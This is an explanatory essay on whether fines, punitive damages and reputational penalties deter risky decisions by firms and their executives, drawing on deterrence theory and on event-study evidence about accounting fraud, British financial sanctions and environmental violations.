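# Do fines and reputational loss deter risky decisions by firm owners and executives?

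## How a penalty on a firm is meant to reach the people who decide

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect a penalty that outweighs the gain. Since the 1960s, economists and lawyers have applied the idea to companies, especially to risky decisions that can harm other people, such as when a chemical plant puts off maintenance, a drug maker plays down a worrying trial, or a bank sells loans it has reason to think are bad. Some of the victims are customers or investors. Harm to people who have no dealings with the firm, such as the plant's neighbours, is called third-party harm.

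The law usually punishes risky decisions by taking money from the firm. But individuals make those decisions, such as putting off maintenance, and a fine deters them only to the extent that they expect to end up worse off themselves. Much of the disagreement over corporate penalties is about how much of the firm's loss reaches them.

### What a firm may have to pay

A fine is money that an offender pays to the state as punishment. Strictly, it is a criminal law term. When a regulator wins a similar sum in a civil case, American lawyers call it a civil penalty, but economists tend to call both fines. Damages go to the people harmed, and courts normally base them on what those people lost.

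Disgorgement instead takes the wrongdoer's net profit for the benefit of the victims, whether or not they lost money. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American share markets, sought more than $4.1 million from a man who had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. He objected that the SEC had not shown that investors lost any money. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the SEC did not have to show such a loss.

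Disgorgement deters little without an added penalty, because someone who has to hand back the profit only if the regulator catches him has little to lose by trying. The SEC's totals for the two were similar in fiscal 2025, at roughly $1.4 billion in disgorgement and $1.3 billion in civil penalties, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Those figures exclude one very large case from 2009 and some sums that the SEC treated as already satisfied elsewhere.

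### Who owes it

Corporate liability is the legal responsibility of the firm itself. Personal liability falls on an individual executive, director or owner, and can be civil or criminal. One act can create both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview of US federal law, a corporation is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if it had expressly forbidden them. The employees are liable too, as is any officer who conspired with them or knowingly helped. Prosecutors choose whether to charge the firm, the people or both. A corporation cannot be jailed, but a court can fine it, put it on probation, confiscate its property or bar it from certain kinds of business.

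Behind the firm stand its shareholders, and limited liability protects them: they can lose what they invested but do not owe the firm's debts. Limited does not mean none. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a company form for AI agents, points out that owners still stand to lose the whole value of their stake, and that existing legal doctrines sometimes reach beyond it. The cap starts to bite when the harm is large relative to the firm. A company with $60 million in assets that owes $100 million pays $60 million, and the other $40 million does not enter its calculations. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it might owe and so not fully deterred by them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts this first in a list of distortions that lead firms to take the wrong amount of care. (Trout works for a company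 that insures AI risks.)

Indemnification and insurance can protect executives who face personal liability. Indemnification is the firm's promise to cover its directors' and officers' legal costs and liabilities, and the firm buys directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance for the same purpose. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) sets the terms. A firm may reimburse an executive for legal fees, settlements, judgments and fines if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the firm's interest, or at least not against it. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A conviction or settlement does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith. If the company sues the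 executive, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the firm may cover the executive's expenses but not the judgment.

Delaware lets a firm insure its executives even against liabilities that it has no power to indemnify. Griffith writes in *D&O Insurance and the Ability of Shareholder Litigation to Deter* that a policy covers individuals' losses that the company cannot indemnify, the company's payments to individuals whom it does indemnify, and the company's own losses when it is a defendant. Baker and Griffith (2007) conclude in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* that how well shareholder suits deter executives depends on the insurer as an intermediary.

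### The path of a fine

A listed company pays an ordinary fine out of cash that would otherwise have gone into investment, dividends or debt repayment, so its value falls by roughly the amount of the fine and its share price drops. Everyone who holds shares when the price falls, including pension funds, loses in proportion to their holding. In a large listed company, most of these owners had no part in the decision that led to the fine.

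A penalty on a firm can reach the decision-maker through her own shares, pay tied to profit or the share price, her job and her later career. Only the loss on her shares is automatic. Otherwise, her board has to cut her bonus or dismiss her, or another board has to decline to hire her later.

Some invented figures make this easier to follow. A decision gains a firm $50 million and costs other people $400 million. Regulators catch such conduct one time in five, and when they do they fine the firm $100 million. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to bear it:

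0.2 × $100 million = $20 million

An expected fine of $20 million against a gain of $50 million leaves the firm $30 million ahead on average. Managers who count only the firm's money would go ahead, although the decision destroys $350 million more than it creates. The fine is already twice the gain, but it would have to exceed $250 million to deter them. Adding disgorgement would not be enough either, because the firm would keep $50 million four times in five and lose $100 million the fifth time, for an average gain of $20 million.

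Now suppose a chief executive who owns 1% of the shares runs the firm. Suppose also that the extra profit earns her a $1 million bonus that nobody later claws back, and that dismissal would cost her $10 million in future pay. How much she stands to gain or lose depends heavily on which of these conditions apply.

| | Regulators miss it (4 in 5) | Regulators catch it (1 in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
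| The firm | +$50m | −$50m | +$30m |
| Chief executive, shares only | +$0.5m | −$0.5m | +$0.3m |
| Shares and bonus | +$1.5m | +$0.5m | +$1.3m |
| Shares and bonus, and the board dismisses her if regulators catch the firm | +$1.5m | −$9.5m | −$0.7m |
| Shares and bonus, but she has sold up and left before the news breaks | +$1.5m | +$1.5m | +$1.5m |

With shares alone, she has a hundredth of the firm's gain and a hundredth of its loss, so she comes out ahead only when the firm does. This aligns her interests with those of the other shareholders but gives her no reason to care about the $400 million. The bonus makes things worse, because she now comes out ahead even when regulators catch the firm. The threat of dismissal is a strong deterrent. In this example, the threat of losing more than $6.5 million in future pay is enough to stop her, with no change to the fine. But if she has already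 sold her shares and left, she can't be dismissed, and the penalty falls on her successor and on whoever bought the shares.

### Where the path breaks

Common sense suggests that executives may leave before a penalty arrives, since investigations can run for years. A low chance of detection also weakens deterrence, and it can do so more than the true odds imply, because decision-makers act on the odds they perceive. If an executive facing a possible $100 million fine puts the chance of discovery at one in twenty rather than one in five, the fine she expects drops from $20 million to $5 million. *How to Punish a Corporation*, by van Rooij and Fine, reports that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chances of punishment, and that corporate offenders tend not to know how regulators enforce the law or what the major cases were.

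Van Rooij and Fine also report that for street crime the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. In theory the two should matter equally, because doubling either the fine or the detection rate raises the expected penalty in the example to $40 million. But real offenders don't seem to reason that way, and they may ignore a threat whose likelihood is below some threshold. Van Rooij and Fine caution that findings about individual criminals need not apply to companies.

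According to van Rooij and Fine, several enforcement agencies have collected well below half of the penalties they imposed, and the US Justice Department has collected only 4%. A bankrupt fraudster is presumably much more likely than a large listed company to leave a fine unpaid, so these figures may be a poor guide to what the biggest firms pay. But if a firm expected to pay only half of what it owed, the $20 million would fall to $10 million.

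Insurance also reduces the loss to shareholders. If a firm owes $100 million in damages and its policy covers $80 million, the immediate cost to shareholders is $20 million. The insurer may recover some of the rest through higher premiums, and a good insurer may charge a careless firm more from the start, which preserves part of the deterrent. But when the profit is bigger than the expected penalty, as in the example, the firm can still go ahead even if the penalty reaches the people who decide.

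### Measuring what shareholders lose

The reputational penalty is the value a firm loses, apart from legal costs, because customers, investors, staff or suppliers deal with it on worse terms after misconduct. Unlike a fine, it has no published amount, so researchers estimate it from the share price. The standard method is the event study, which measures how far a share price moves on a piece of news beyond what the overall market's movement would explain.

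MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes how to run an event study. The researcher picks an event and a window of days around it. The researcher then estimates how the share normally moves with the market, using data from an earlier period, for instance the 120 trading days before the window. In the usual version, the market model, the normal return on a given day is α + β × (market return), where β is the share's sensitivity to the market and α is its expected return when the market return is zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one.

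Say a company is worth $10 billion, with a β of 1.2 and an α of about zero. On the day a newspaper reveals that it hid safety defects, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 6.2%. Given its α and β, a fall of 1.2% would have been normal, so the abnormal return is −5%, a loss of $500 million. If investors expect fines, damages and legal fees of $150 million, that leaves $350 million, which much of the research on reputation would treat as the reputational penalty. This measure is indirect because the remainder also reflects anything else investors learned that day.

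An event study can't easily detect the effect of a small penalty. A $100 million fine on this company is 1% of its value, and many shares move that much on a day without news. A fall of that size at one firm could be chance, so researchers average over many firms. MacKinlay warns that in a small sample one or two firms can determine the result. The method also assumes that the market takes in news quickly and rationally. If investors partly expected the revelation, some of the fall came earlier, which is one reason researchers also look at the days before the event. Even a well-done event study measures only what shareholders lost, not the harm to the neighbours or what happened to the executive.

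### Owners with more votes than money at stake

Many firms are run by an owner rather than by an employee with a small holding. An owner's cash-flow rights, the share of profits and losses they bear, can differ from their voting rights, the share of votes they cast. This can happen under a dual-class structure, in which the company issues one class of share with more votes than another. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of the founder's shares carries ten votes while each of the others carries one. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, and is therefore a controlling shareholder, an owner with enough votes to choose the board.

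A $100 million fine costs this founder $10 million, ten times what it cost the chief executive with a 1% stake. But any dismissal would have to come from a board that owes its seats to the founder.

Some economists think that fines and damages are too small, and that they would deter firms if they were as large as the expected harm. Others argue that customers and investors already cost a misbehaving firm more than regulators do. Many lawyers doubt that a penalty on the firm reaches the person responsible, and want executives themselves to pay or go to prison. Advocates of supervision reply that some harms are too large to compensate for afterwards, so inspectors or licensing bodies have to step in before they happen. The question arises again with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a few people there make the decisions, the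 potential rewards are very large, and the worst harm could exceed any firm's ability to pay.

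## The case for fines and damages as large as the expected harm

If a firm still profits after a $100 million fine, the obvious remedy is a larger fine, and economists have a formula for its size. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had the basic idea in 1789, but economists mostly ignored the subject until Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when doing so is worth more to them than anything else they could do with their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary and murder.

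He also asked how much crime a society should put up with, which sounds odd until one remembers that preventing crime costs money. His measure of the total loss to society is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offenses, and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with the probability of conviction, p. The last term is society's loss from punishment. In it, f is the offender's loss from each punishment, pO is the number of offenses punished, and b converts the offender's loss into society's loss. For a fine, b is roughly zero, because other people receive whatever the offender pays. For prison, b is more than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and taxpayers pay for the guards.

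### Harm divided by the probability of paying

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive the rule for setting a fine from a single comparison. Someone who is indifferent to risk commits a harmful act only if the gain, g, exceeds the expected fine, p × F. If the government sets the fine so that p × F equals the harm, h, people commit the act only when g exceeds h, meaning only when it does more good than harm. The right fine is therefore

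F = h / p

In the earlier example, the decision does $400 million of harm and regulators catch such conduct one time in five, so the fine should be $400 million ÷ 0.2 = $2 billion, twenty times the fine the firm actually faced. With this fine, the firm would lose $350 million on average by going ahead ($50 million − 0.2 × $2 billion), which is what the decision costs society as a whole.

Any fine over $250 million would have stopped this firm, but regulators often don't know what a firm stands to gain. If another firm could make $300 million from the same conduct, a $250 million fine would not stop it, even though the harm exceeds the gain by $100 million. The $2 billion fine would stop both firms. It would not stop a firm that stood to gain $500 million, and supporters of the rule think it shouldn't, because that firm gains more than everyone else loses.

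Setting the penalty equal to the harm is harder to accept when the gain comes from something like fraud. For Becker, if an offense always does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing, the best number of offenses is zero, and the penalty only has to be high enough to eliminate them. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers would not count the gains from harmful acts, which would call for more, and possibly complete, deterrence. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, shows that matching the damage and punishing enough to deter are both special cases of a more general rule, under which the punishment equals the net cost of adjusting penalties so that one more crime occurs. In practice, a penalty for conduct with no redeeming value must exceed the gain, while a penalty for the side effects of useful work, such as running a chemical plant, should match the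 harm.

Charging for the full harm also affects how much useful work firms do. Suppose the law fines a plant for a leak only if it failed to install the required safety equipment. A plant that has the equipment pays nothing for the leaks that still occur, so its products are too cheap and it makes too many of them. Under strict liability, which means liability regardless of fault, the plant pays for every leak, so the price of its products reflects the damage. Polinsky and Shavell regard this as a fundamental advantage of strict liability over rules that excuse any firm that meets a safety standard.

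Many risky decisions turn out to do no harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The government can fine the firm $10 million if the tank ruptures, or fine it $1 million for using the tank at all. The two fines deter equally well if the firm is sure to pay either one, but the firm is more likely to be able to afford $1 million.

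If deterrence depends only on the product of p and F, the government could catch half as many offenders, double the fine to $4 billion, and save money on inspectors without losing any deterrence. By this logic, the best policy is the largest fine an offender can pay and very little detection. Polinsky and Shavell note that many scholars find this unrealistic, and they give reasons not to go that far. One is that most people dislike risk, and a small chance of ruin exposes them to a lot of it. Becker suspected that judges and juries might refuse to convict if penalties were very high. He also knew of the common claim that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which van Rooij and Fine repeat for street crime. In his theory, that would mean that offenders enjoy taking risks.

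Actual fines are far below this limit. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary penalties on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations caused. Under the formula, penalties should exceed 100% of the harm whenever some offenders escape. The estimate leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the firms paid more than 33% in total.

### Why money rather than prison

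Becker preferred fines mainly because they cost society little. By comparison, the United States spent about $1 billion on prisons, probation and parole in 1965, not counting the value of the offenders' lost time. A fine also brings in money that can compensate victims. Critics objected that fines let people buy the right to break the law. Becker replied that a prison term also puts a price on breaking the law, measured in time instead of money.

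Polinsky and Shavell justify this preference with a short proof. If an offender faces a prison term but could afford a larger fine, the government could raise the fine and shorten the sentence, keeping the overall threat the same while saving on prison costs. It should therefore use prison only after fining the offender everything they have. Fines are much better suited to large companies, which can pay a great deal, than to burglars, most of whom have little money.

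Becker applied this to antitrust law, which prohibits firms from conspiring to restrict competition. If fines matched the harm, he saw no need to imprison anyone, break up companies or order them to stop. Firms would drop any harmful arrangement because it would no longer be profitable. If some arrangements did more good than harm, as a few economists believed, those would continue and the fines would compensate the public. He admitted that courts would struggle to measure the harm and would make serious mistakes, and that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns.

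### Punitive damages

The same formula applies when victims sue. With ordinary damages, a firm that escapes four suits in five pays only a fifth of the harm on average. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, can make up the difference. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example, total damages should be $2 billion, with $400 million in compensation and $1.6 billion in punitive damages. Becker had already justified triple damages in American antitrust suits this way. Tripling makes average damages equal to the harm if defendants lose one time in three. The law professor Gabriel Weil has since applied similar reasoning to harm from AI.

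American courts do not follow this approach. Calandrillo (2010) criticizes them for awarding punitive damages only when the conduct was morally reprehensible or intentional. He argues that defendants who previously escaped liability, by design or by luck, should pay punitive damages even if their behavior was not egregious. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behavior can deter too much and raise prices.

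The Supreme Court has also limited the multiplier, holding in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* that punitive damages in maritime cases may not exceed compensatory damages. Damages can therefore at most double, which is enough to offset the chance of escaping liability only if defendants pay at least half the time. In the example, doubling would raise expected damages to only $160 million, well short of the $400 million harm. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticizes the Court for basing the cap on the median ratio in samples of past verdicts. The multiplier suggests a different criticism, that the right ratio depends on how likely the defendant was to escape liability. The case arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which nobody could have missed, so on this theory there was little reason to award any punitive damages.

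### Leaving the firm to discipline its own people

A fine of h/p gives the firm the right incentive, but the firm still has to pass that incentive on to its staff. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it will, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm will write contracts and monitor employees to reduce it. If the employee can pay, it may not matter whether the law fines the firm or the employee, since the two can agree between themselves who bears the cost. But hardly any employee could pay $2 billion, so if the fine fell on the employee alone, most of it would go unpaid and the firm would have much less to fear.

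Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, write that a firm with this incentive can fire people who fix prices, pay law-abiding managers more, screen new staff and tighten its financial controls. The firm can often identify the culprit more cheaply than the government can.

A fine this large would also affect the chief executive in the earlier example, who owns 1% of the shares. She would lose $19.5 million if regulators caught the firm, and $3.5 million on average. Even with her $1 million bonus, going ahead would cost her $2.5 million on average, without any threat of dismissal. But if she expected to sell her shares and leave before the news broke, she would still come out $1.5 million ahead. Supporters of corporate fines would reply that a board facing an average loss of $350 million has a strong reason to make her hold her shares for longer.

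Polinsky and Shavell admit that this will not always work. The worst a firm can do to its employees is cut their pay or dismiss them, and that may not be enough to stop them from, say, rigging bids. They think it may then be worth jailing the employees, even if the firm can pay the whole fine.

### When a large fine discourages a firm from looking

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) found a problem within the theory. A firm that investigates its own staff deters some violations, but it also uncovers others that the government would have missed. If the firm has to pay for every violation that comes to light, investigating can increase the total amount it pays.

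Suppose ten employees a year break a rule and each violation does $2 million of harm. The government catches one violation in five, so it sets the fine at $10 million for each one it catches. An internal audit would cost $1 million a year and cut violations to six, but the government would then learn of half of those.

| | Violations | Chance of detection | Fine for each | Expected fines | Fines plus audit |
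|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10 | 20% | $10m | $20m | $20m |
| Audit, same fine | 6 | 50% | $10m | $30m | $31m |
| Audit, reduced fine | 6 | 50% | $4m | $12m | $13m |

The audit costs $1 million and prevents $8 million of harm, but with the same fine it leaves the firm $11 million worse off, so the firm has a reason not to audit. A larger fine strengthens that reason, because each violation the audit uncovers then costs the firm more.

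The $10 million fine causes this problem because it was based on a one in five chance of detection. Once the audit raises the chance to one in two, h/p falls to $4 million. With a $4 million fine, the audit saves the firm $7 million, the same amount it saves society.

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty for any firm that fails to monitor its staff, investigate suspicions and report what it finds, and a lower one for firms that do all three. The lower penalty still equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, because a firm that paid nothing for its remaining violations would produce too much and have less reason to prevent them.

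Penalizing a firm much more for staying silent about wrongdoing than for reporting it also makes the firm's threats to investigate and report its own staff more believable. An investigation costs money and starts only after the damage is done, so employees may suspect that their employer would rather keep quiet. The larger penalty for silence gives them more reason to expect the firm to turn them in.

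Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about firms that report their own violations. If a violator faces a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, its expected fine is $100, so reducing the fine to $99 for violators that report themselves should persuade them to do so, with almost no loss of deterrence. The government then spends less on detection and can start cleaning up harm such as a toxic leak earlier. In the $2 billion example, the fine for a firm that reported itself would be just under $400 million. A firm would accept that only if it believed that regulators had at least a one-in-five chance of catching it.

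American law had already moved in this direction. The federal sentencing guidelines for corporations, in force since 1991, reduce fines for firms that carry out certain compliance duties, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states protected companies' internal environmental audits in some way. Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither gave firms adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Deciding which firms deserve leniency is part of the difficulty. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, courts and agencies typically ask whether the firm had internal compliance structures. But a firm can have a large compliance department that rarely finds anything, so this test may reward firms that only appear to police themselves.

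### What the argument takes for granted

All these calculations use the true probability of detection, not the one executives perceive. Polinsky and Shavell adjust the formula so that the perceived probability times the perceived fine equals the harm. If executives think the chance of detection is one in twenty, the fine in the example has to rise from $2 billion to $8 billion. More inspections may also have little effect for a year or more if firms are slow to notice them. In *Battle for our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) question whether people calculate at all. They draw on evidence from psychology that people make most decisions intuitively and care about others, and that the law deters partly by expressing society's condemnation.

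The firm must also be able to pay. Dividing by a small probability produces very large fines, and a company worth $1 billion can't pay $2 billion.

Finally, the firm's managers have to act for its shareholders. Arlen and Kraakman assume that firms police their staff in whatever way maximizes profit. They consider this reasonable for companies run by a few owners, which made up more than 95% of the firms convicted in US federal courts between 1984 and 1988, according to a study they cite. In a listed company, managers bear much of the burden of preventing and policing misconduct but do not directly pay the fine. Arlen and Kraakman reply that these managers still care a good deal about profits, and that where they don't, corporate liability will deter less but its best design stays the same. In those cases, they would add incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors or rewards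 for employees who report wrongdoing.

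## The case that markets punish misconduct more than regulators do

The formula for an ideal fine includes only what the state or a court takes, and leaves out the reputational penalty. Some economists think this penalty is much larger than most fines and, for certain kinds of misconduct, makes up most of what a firm loses.

### Why a trusted firm has something to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that a firm will keep its promises without a court to enforce them only if cheating would lose it more in future profit than it would gain. For that to hold, the firm's price must be far enough above its costs.

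Suppose a manufacturer sells a million brake pads a year. A good pad costs $100 to make and a bad one $60, and drivers can't tell the difference until they have used them. By switching to bad pads, the firm would save $40 million this year, but its customers would then find out and never come back. At a price of $110, an honest firm earns $10 million a year. If the interest rate is 10%, a permanent income of $10 million a year is worth $100 million today, so the firm would lose more than it gained by cheating. If competition pushed the price down to $102, the future income would be worth only $20 million, and the firm would make more money by cheating.

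In symbols, with a price P, a cost of G for a good product and B for a bad one, and an interest rate r, honesty pays if

(P − G) / r > G − B

Here that means a price above $104. Klein and Leffler compare the price with "salvageable" costs, which a firm could recover if it closed, for instance by selling its machines. A firm can't recover what it spent building a brand if the brand is disgraced, so a well-known name gives it more to lose.

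None of this requires a regulator, but the victims must do business with the firm, find out that it cheated them and be able to go elsewhere. People who live next to a chemical plant but never bought anything from it can't punish it by taking their business away. For this reason, Karpoff and Lott (1993) argued in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* that reputational losses would be small or negligible when the victims didn't do business with the firm.

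The results for fraud were different. According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff works, the companies in the 1993 study lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and legal costs of all kinds explained only 5.5% of the drop. *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime* (Alexander, 1999) also found reputational losses after frauds on private parties.

### What false accounts cost shareholders

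Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied the idea to a much larger set of cases. They collected all 585 enforcement actions that the SEC and the Justice Department started between 1978 and 2002 against firms that had misstated their accounts, and followed each one until November 2005.

The legal penalties for most of these firms were light. Regulators fined only 47 of them, and the median fine was $890,000. Shareholders brought class actions, in which many investors sue together, in 231 cases. Fines and settlements combined averaged $23.5 million per firm, but a few very large cases account for much of that. WorldCom's fine alone was $2.28 billion, later reduced to $750 million.

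The share-price losses were far bigger. Bad news about a firm's accounts usually comes out in stages. On the day of the first sign of trouble, such as an auditor's departure or the firm's own admission, shares fell an average of 25% relative to the market. The average fall was 14% when a firm announced that it was under investigation, and almost 10% when regulators first disclosed a case. These averages cover different groups of firms, so one can't add them up. Karpoff and colleagues instead added up each firm's abnormal returns on the days when news came out. For the 384 firms with the necessary share-price and accounting data, losses averaged 38% and totaled $152.5 billion.

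They then divided this total into four parts:

total loss = fines + class-action settlements + price correction + lost reputation

The price correction removes the amount by which the shares had been overpriced. For example, investors might value a firm with $100 of assets in its accounts at 1.5 times that figure, or $150. If managers falsely add $10 of assets, the firm's market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, it falls back to $150, and shareholders lose $15 even if nobody fines the firm and no customer leaves. To estimate the correction for real firms, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied the largest annual write-off after the misconduct by the typical ratio of market value to book value in the firm's industry.

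They could look up the fines and settlements, and they assumed that investors had, on average, guessed these amounts correctly when the news broke. They subtracted all three and counted the remainder as lost reputation.

| Part of the loss | Total for 384 firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0bn | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | $8.6bn | 5.6% |
| Price correction | $37.4bn | 24.5% |
| Remainder (lost reputation) | $101.5bn | 66.6% |

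The reputational loss is about 7.5 times the fines and settlements combined. For every $1 by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when investors learned the truth, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

### What else the remainder may contain

The $101.5 billion was calculated by subtraction rather than observed directly, so it includes every error in the other three items and any fall in the shares that had another cause. Karpoff and colleagues also define reputation broadly, counting the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls, which a firm might have to bear even if all its customers still trusted it. The figure includes lawyers' fees too, but if those fees had equaled all the fines and settlements, the remainder would still be more than half of the loss.

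A large error is most likely in the estimate of the price correction. Suppose a company reports a profit of $11 million, and investors value it at 30 times that, or $330 million, because they think it is growing fast. It actually earned $10 million and is barely growing, so investors who knew this would value it at 15 times profit, or $150 million. When the truth comes out, shareholders lose $180 million. Multiplying the false $1 million of profit by 30 gives a correction of only $30 million, so the other $150 million would count as lost reputation, even if every customer and lender carried on as before.

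For this kind of error to explain the whole remainder, the true correction would have to average 3.7 times the estimate. That seems possible for a fast-growing technology company but a lot to assume for the entire sample. When Karpoff and colleagues raised the market-to-book ratio by half, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. They also tried basing the correction on restated earnings instead of write-offs, which made the correction smaller.

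Another worry is that some of these firms were already failing and had falsified their accounts to hide it. About half of the 384 went out of business or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. If their shares were going to become worthless anyway, reputation didn't cause the loss. But among the 194 firms that survived, the remainder attributed to reputation was even larger, at 73% of the loss.

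Some evidence also suggests that trading partners changed their behavior. Karpoff and colleagues cite work by Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs on other kinds of misconduct, which linked reputational losses to lower earnings and more expensive financing afterwards. In their own data, lost reputation made up more of the loss at firms with research spending or many intangible assets, whose partners presumably have to take more on trust. This evidence is fairly weak, because neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reputational losses also varied widely, and for 78 of the 384 firms the estimated loss was zero or less.

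### A cleaner test in Britain

The market's punishment is hard to measure in American cases because the news comes out gradually over years. Before about 2011, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, normally kept its investigations secret until they were finished, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation in a single statement. The London Stock Exchange did the same for the smaller companies it supervised. British shareholders almost never sued, so investors didn't have to guess what a later lawsuit might cost.

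Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used these announcements to measure reputational losses. Of the 341 cases from 2001 to 2011, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown or the company had released other news at the same time, which left 40 cases.

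In 26 of these, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or telling the market about bad news too late. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, usually through weak checks against money laundering or failures to report trades. All figures below are averages, as a percentage of the firm's market value.

| Who was harmed | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Remainder |
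|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation combined. Where the firm had wronged customers or investors, the loss was about 7.5 times that combined total, the same ratio as in the American accounting cases. Where the firm had wronged third parties, the shares rose slightly, but the rise was well within the range of chance.

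Armour and colleagues found that the losses were no larger for mis-selling, which makes money, than for a failure such as leaving customers' data unprotected, which doesn't obviously make any. This counts against another explanation, that the shares fell because the firm had to give up a profitable practice. They also found that larger fines did not go with larger reputational losses, so investors don't seem to have used the fine to judge how bad the misconduct was.

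Forty cases is a small sample. When Armour and colleagues put almost all of the excluded cases back in, the average fall shrank to 0.92%. That was no longer significantly different from zero on a standard test of the average, though it was on a test less sensitive to extreme values. The third-party result comes from only 14 cases, and given its margin of error, the true figure could be a loss of 1.5%. However, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it is consistent with a much larger body of evidence on pollution.

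### Polluters lose about what the law takes

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the share-price losses of firms that broke environmental laws with what the violations cost them in fines, damages and cleanup. The losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. They concluded that legal penalties discipline these firms more than reputational losses do.

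The asset manager Mirova's summary, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average. In the cases with data on penalties, the share price fell by only 0.62% while legal costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, so the figures show no reputational loss. Shareholders presumably expected some of these costs already, or learned about them on other days. When cases that first made the news at settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that result could have been due to chance. Share prices fell more in cases that ended in larger fines, but the type of harm made no difference.

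Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the original analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and got the same result. They then looked at more recent violations and found smaller share-price falls and still no significant reputational penalty on average. The original sample ends before social media and before many investors took an interest in the environment, both of which might have been expected to increase the penalty.

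The evidence therefore fits Karpoff and Lott's 1993 prediction. Investors mark a company down heavily when it has broken the trust of people it does business with. When it harms outsiders, they mark it down by roughly the amount they expect it to pay in legal penalties.

The earlier example, in which a firm gains $50 million and has a one in five chance of a $100 million fine, shows how much this can matter. If the victims are outsiders, the firm goes ahead, as before. If they are customers, and the firm also loses 7.5 times the fine in reputation, the total is $850 million:

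0.2 × $850 million = $170 million

Now the firm expects to lose $120 million on average, with no change in the law.

This also changes the ideal fine. The decision did $400 million of harm, so the formula gave a fine of $2 billion. If a firm that is caught also loses $750 million from damage to its reputation, a fine of $1.25 billion is enough. For harm to third parties, the fine has to stay at $2 billion because the firm has no reputational loss. By this logic, regulators should demand more from firms that harm third parties. In the British cases, total payments were instead lower for third-party harm, averaging 0.19% of market value, compared with 0.31% for harm to customers or investors.

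### Scandals that don't fit neatly

Many scandals have more than one kind of victim. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which came to light in 2015, polluted the air and also deceived customers who had paid for clean diesel cars. The company's shares fell sharply, but this doesn't show that investors cared about the pollution, because the company had also cheated its customers and faced enormous fines. Similarly, a bribe to a foreign official mostly harms rival firms and the public in that country, but a company that hides the bribe in its accounts also misleads its investors. Congress recognized this connection in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which created the accounting rules that all 585 firms in the American study had broken.

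Investors' reaction to General Motors is harder to explain. The company's faulty ignition switches killed more than 100 people, including people in its own cars, yet investors at first reacted far less than they did to Volkswagen's fraud. If only broken trust with customers mattered, the reaction should have been severe. Investors may have thought buyers would forgive a defect more easily than a deliberate fraud.

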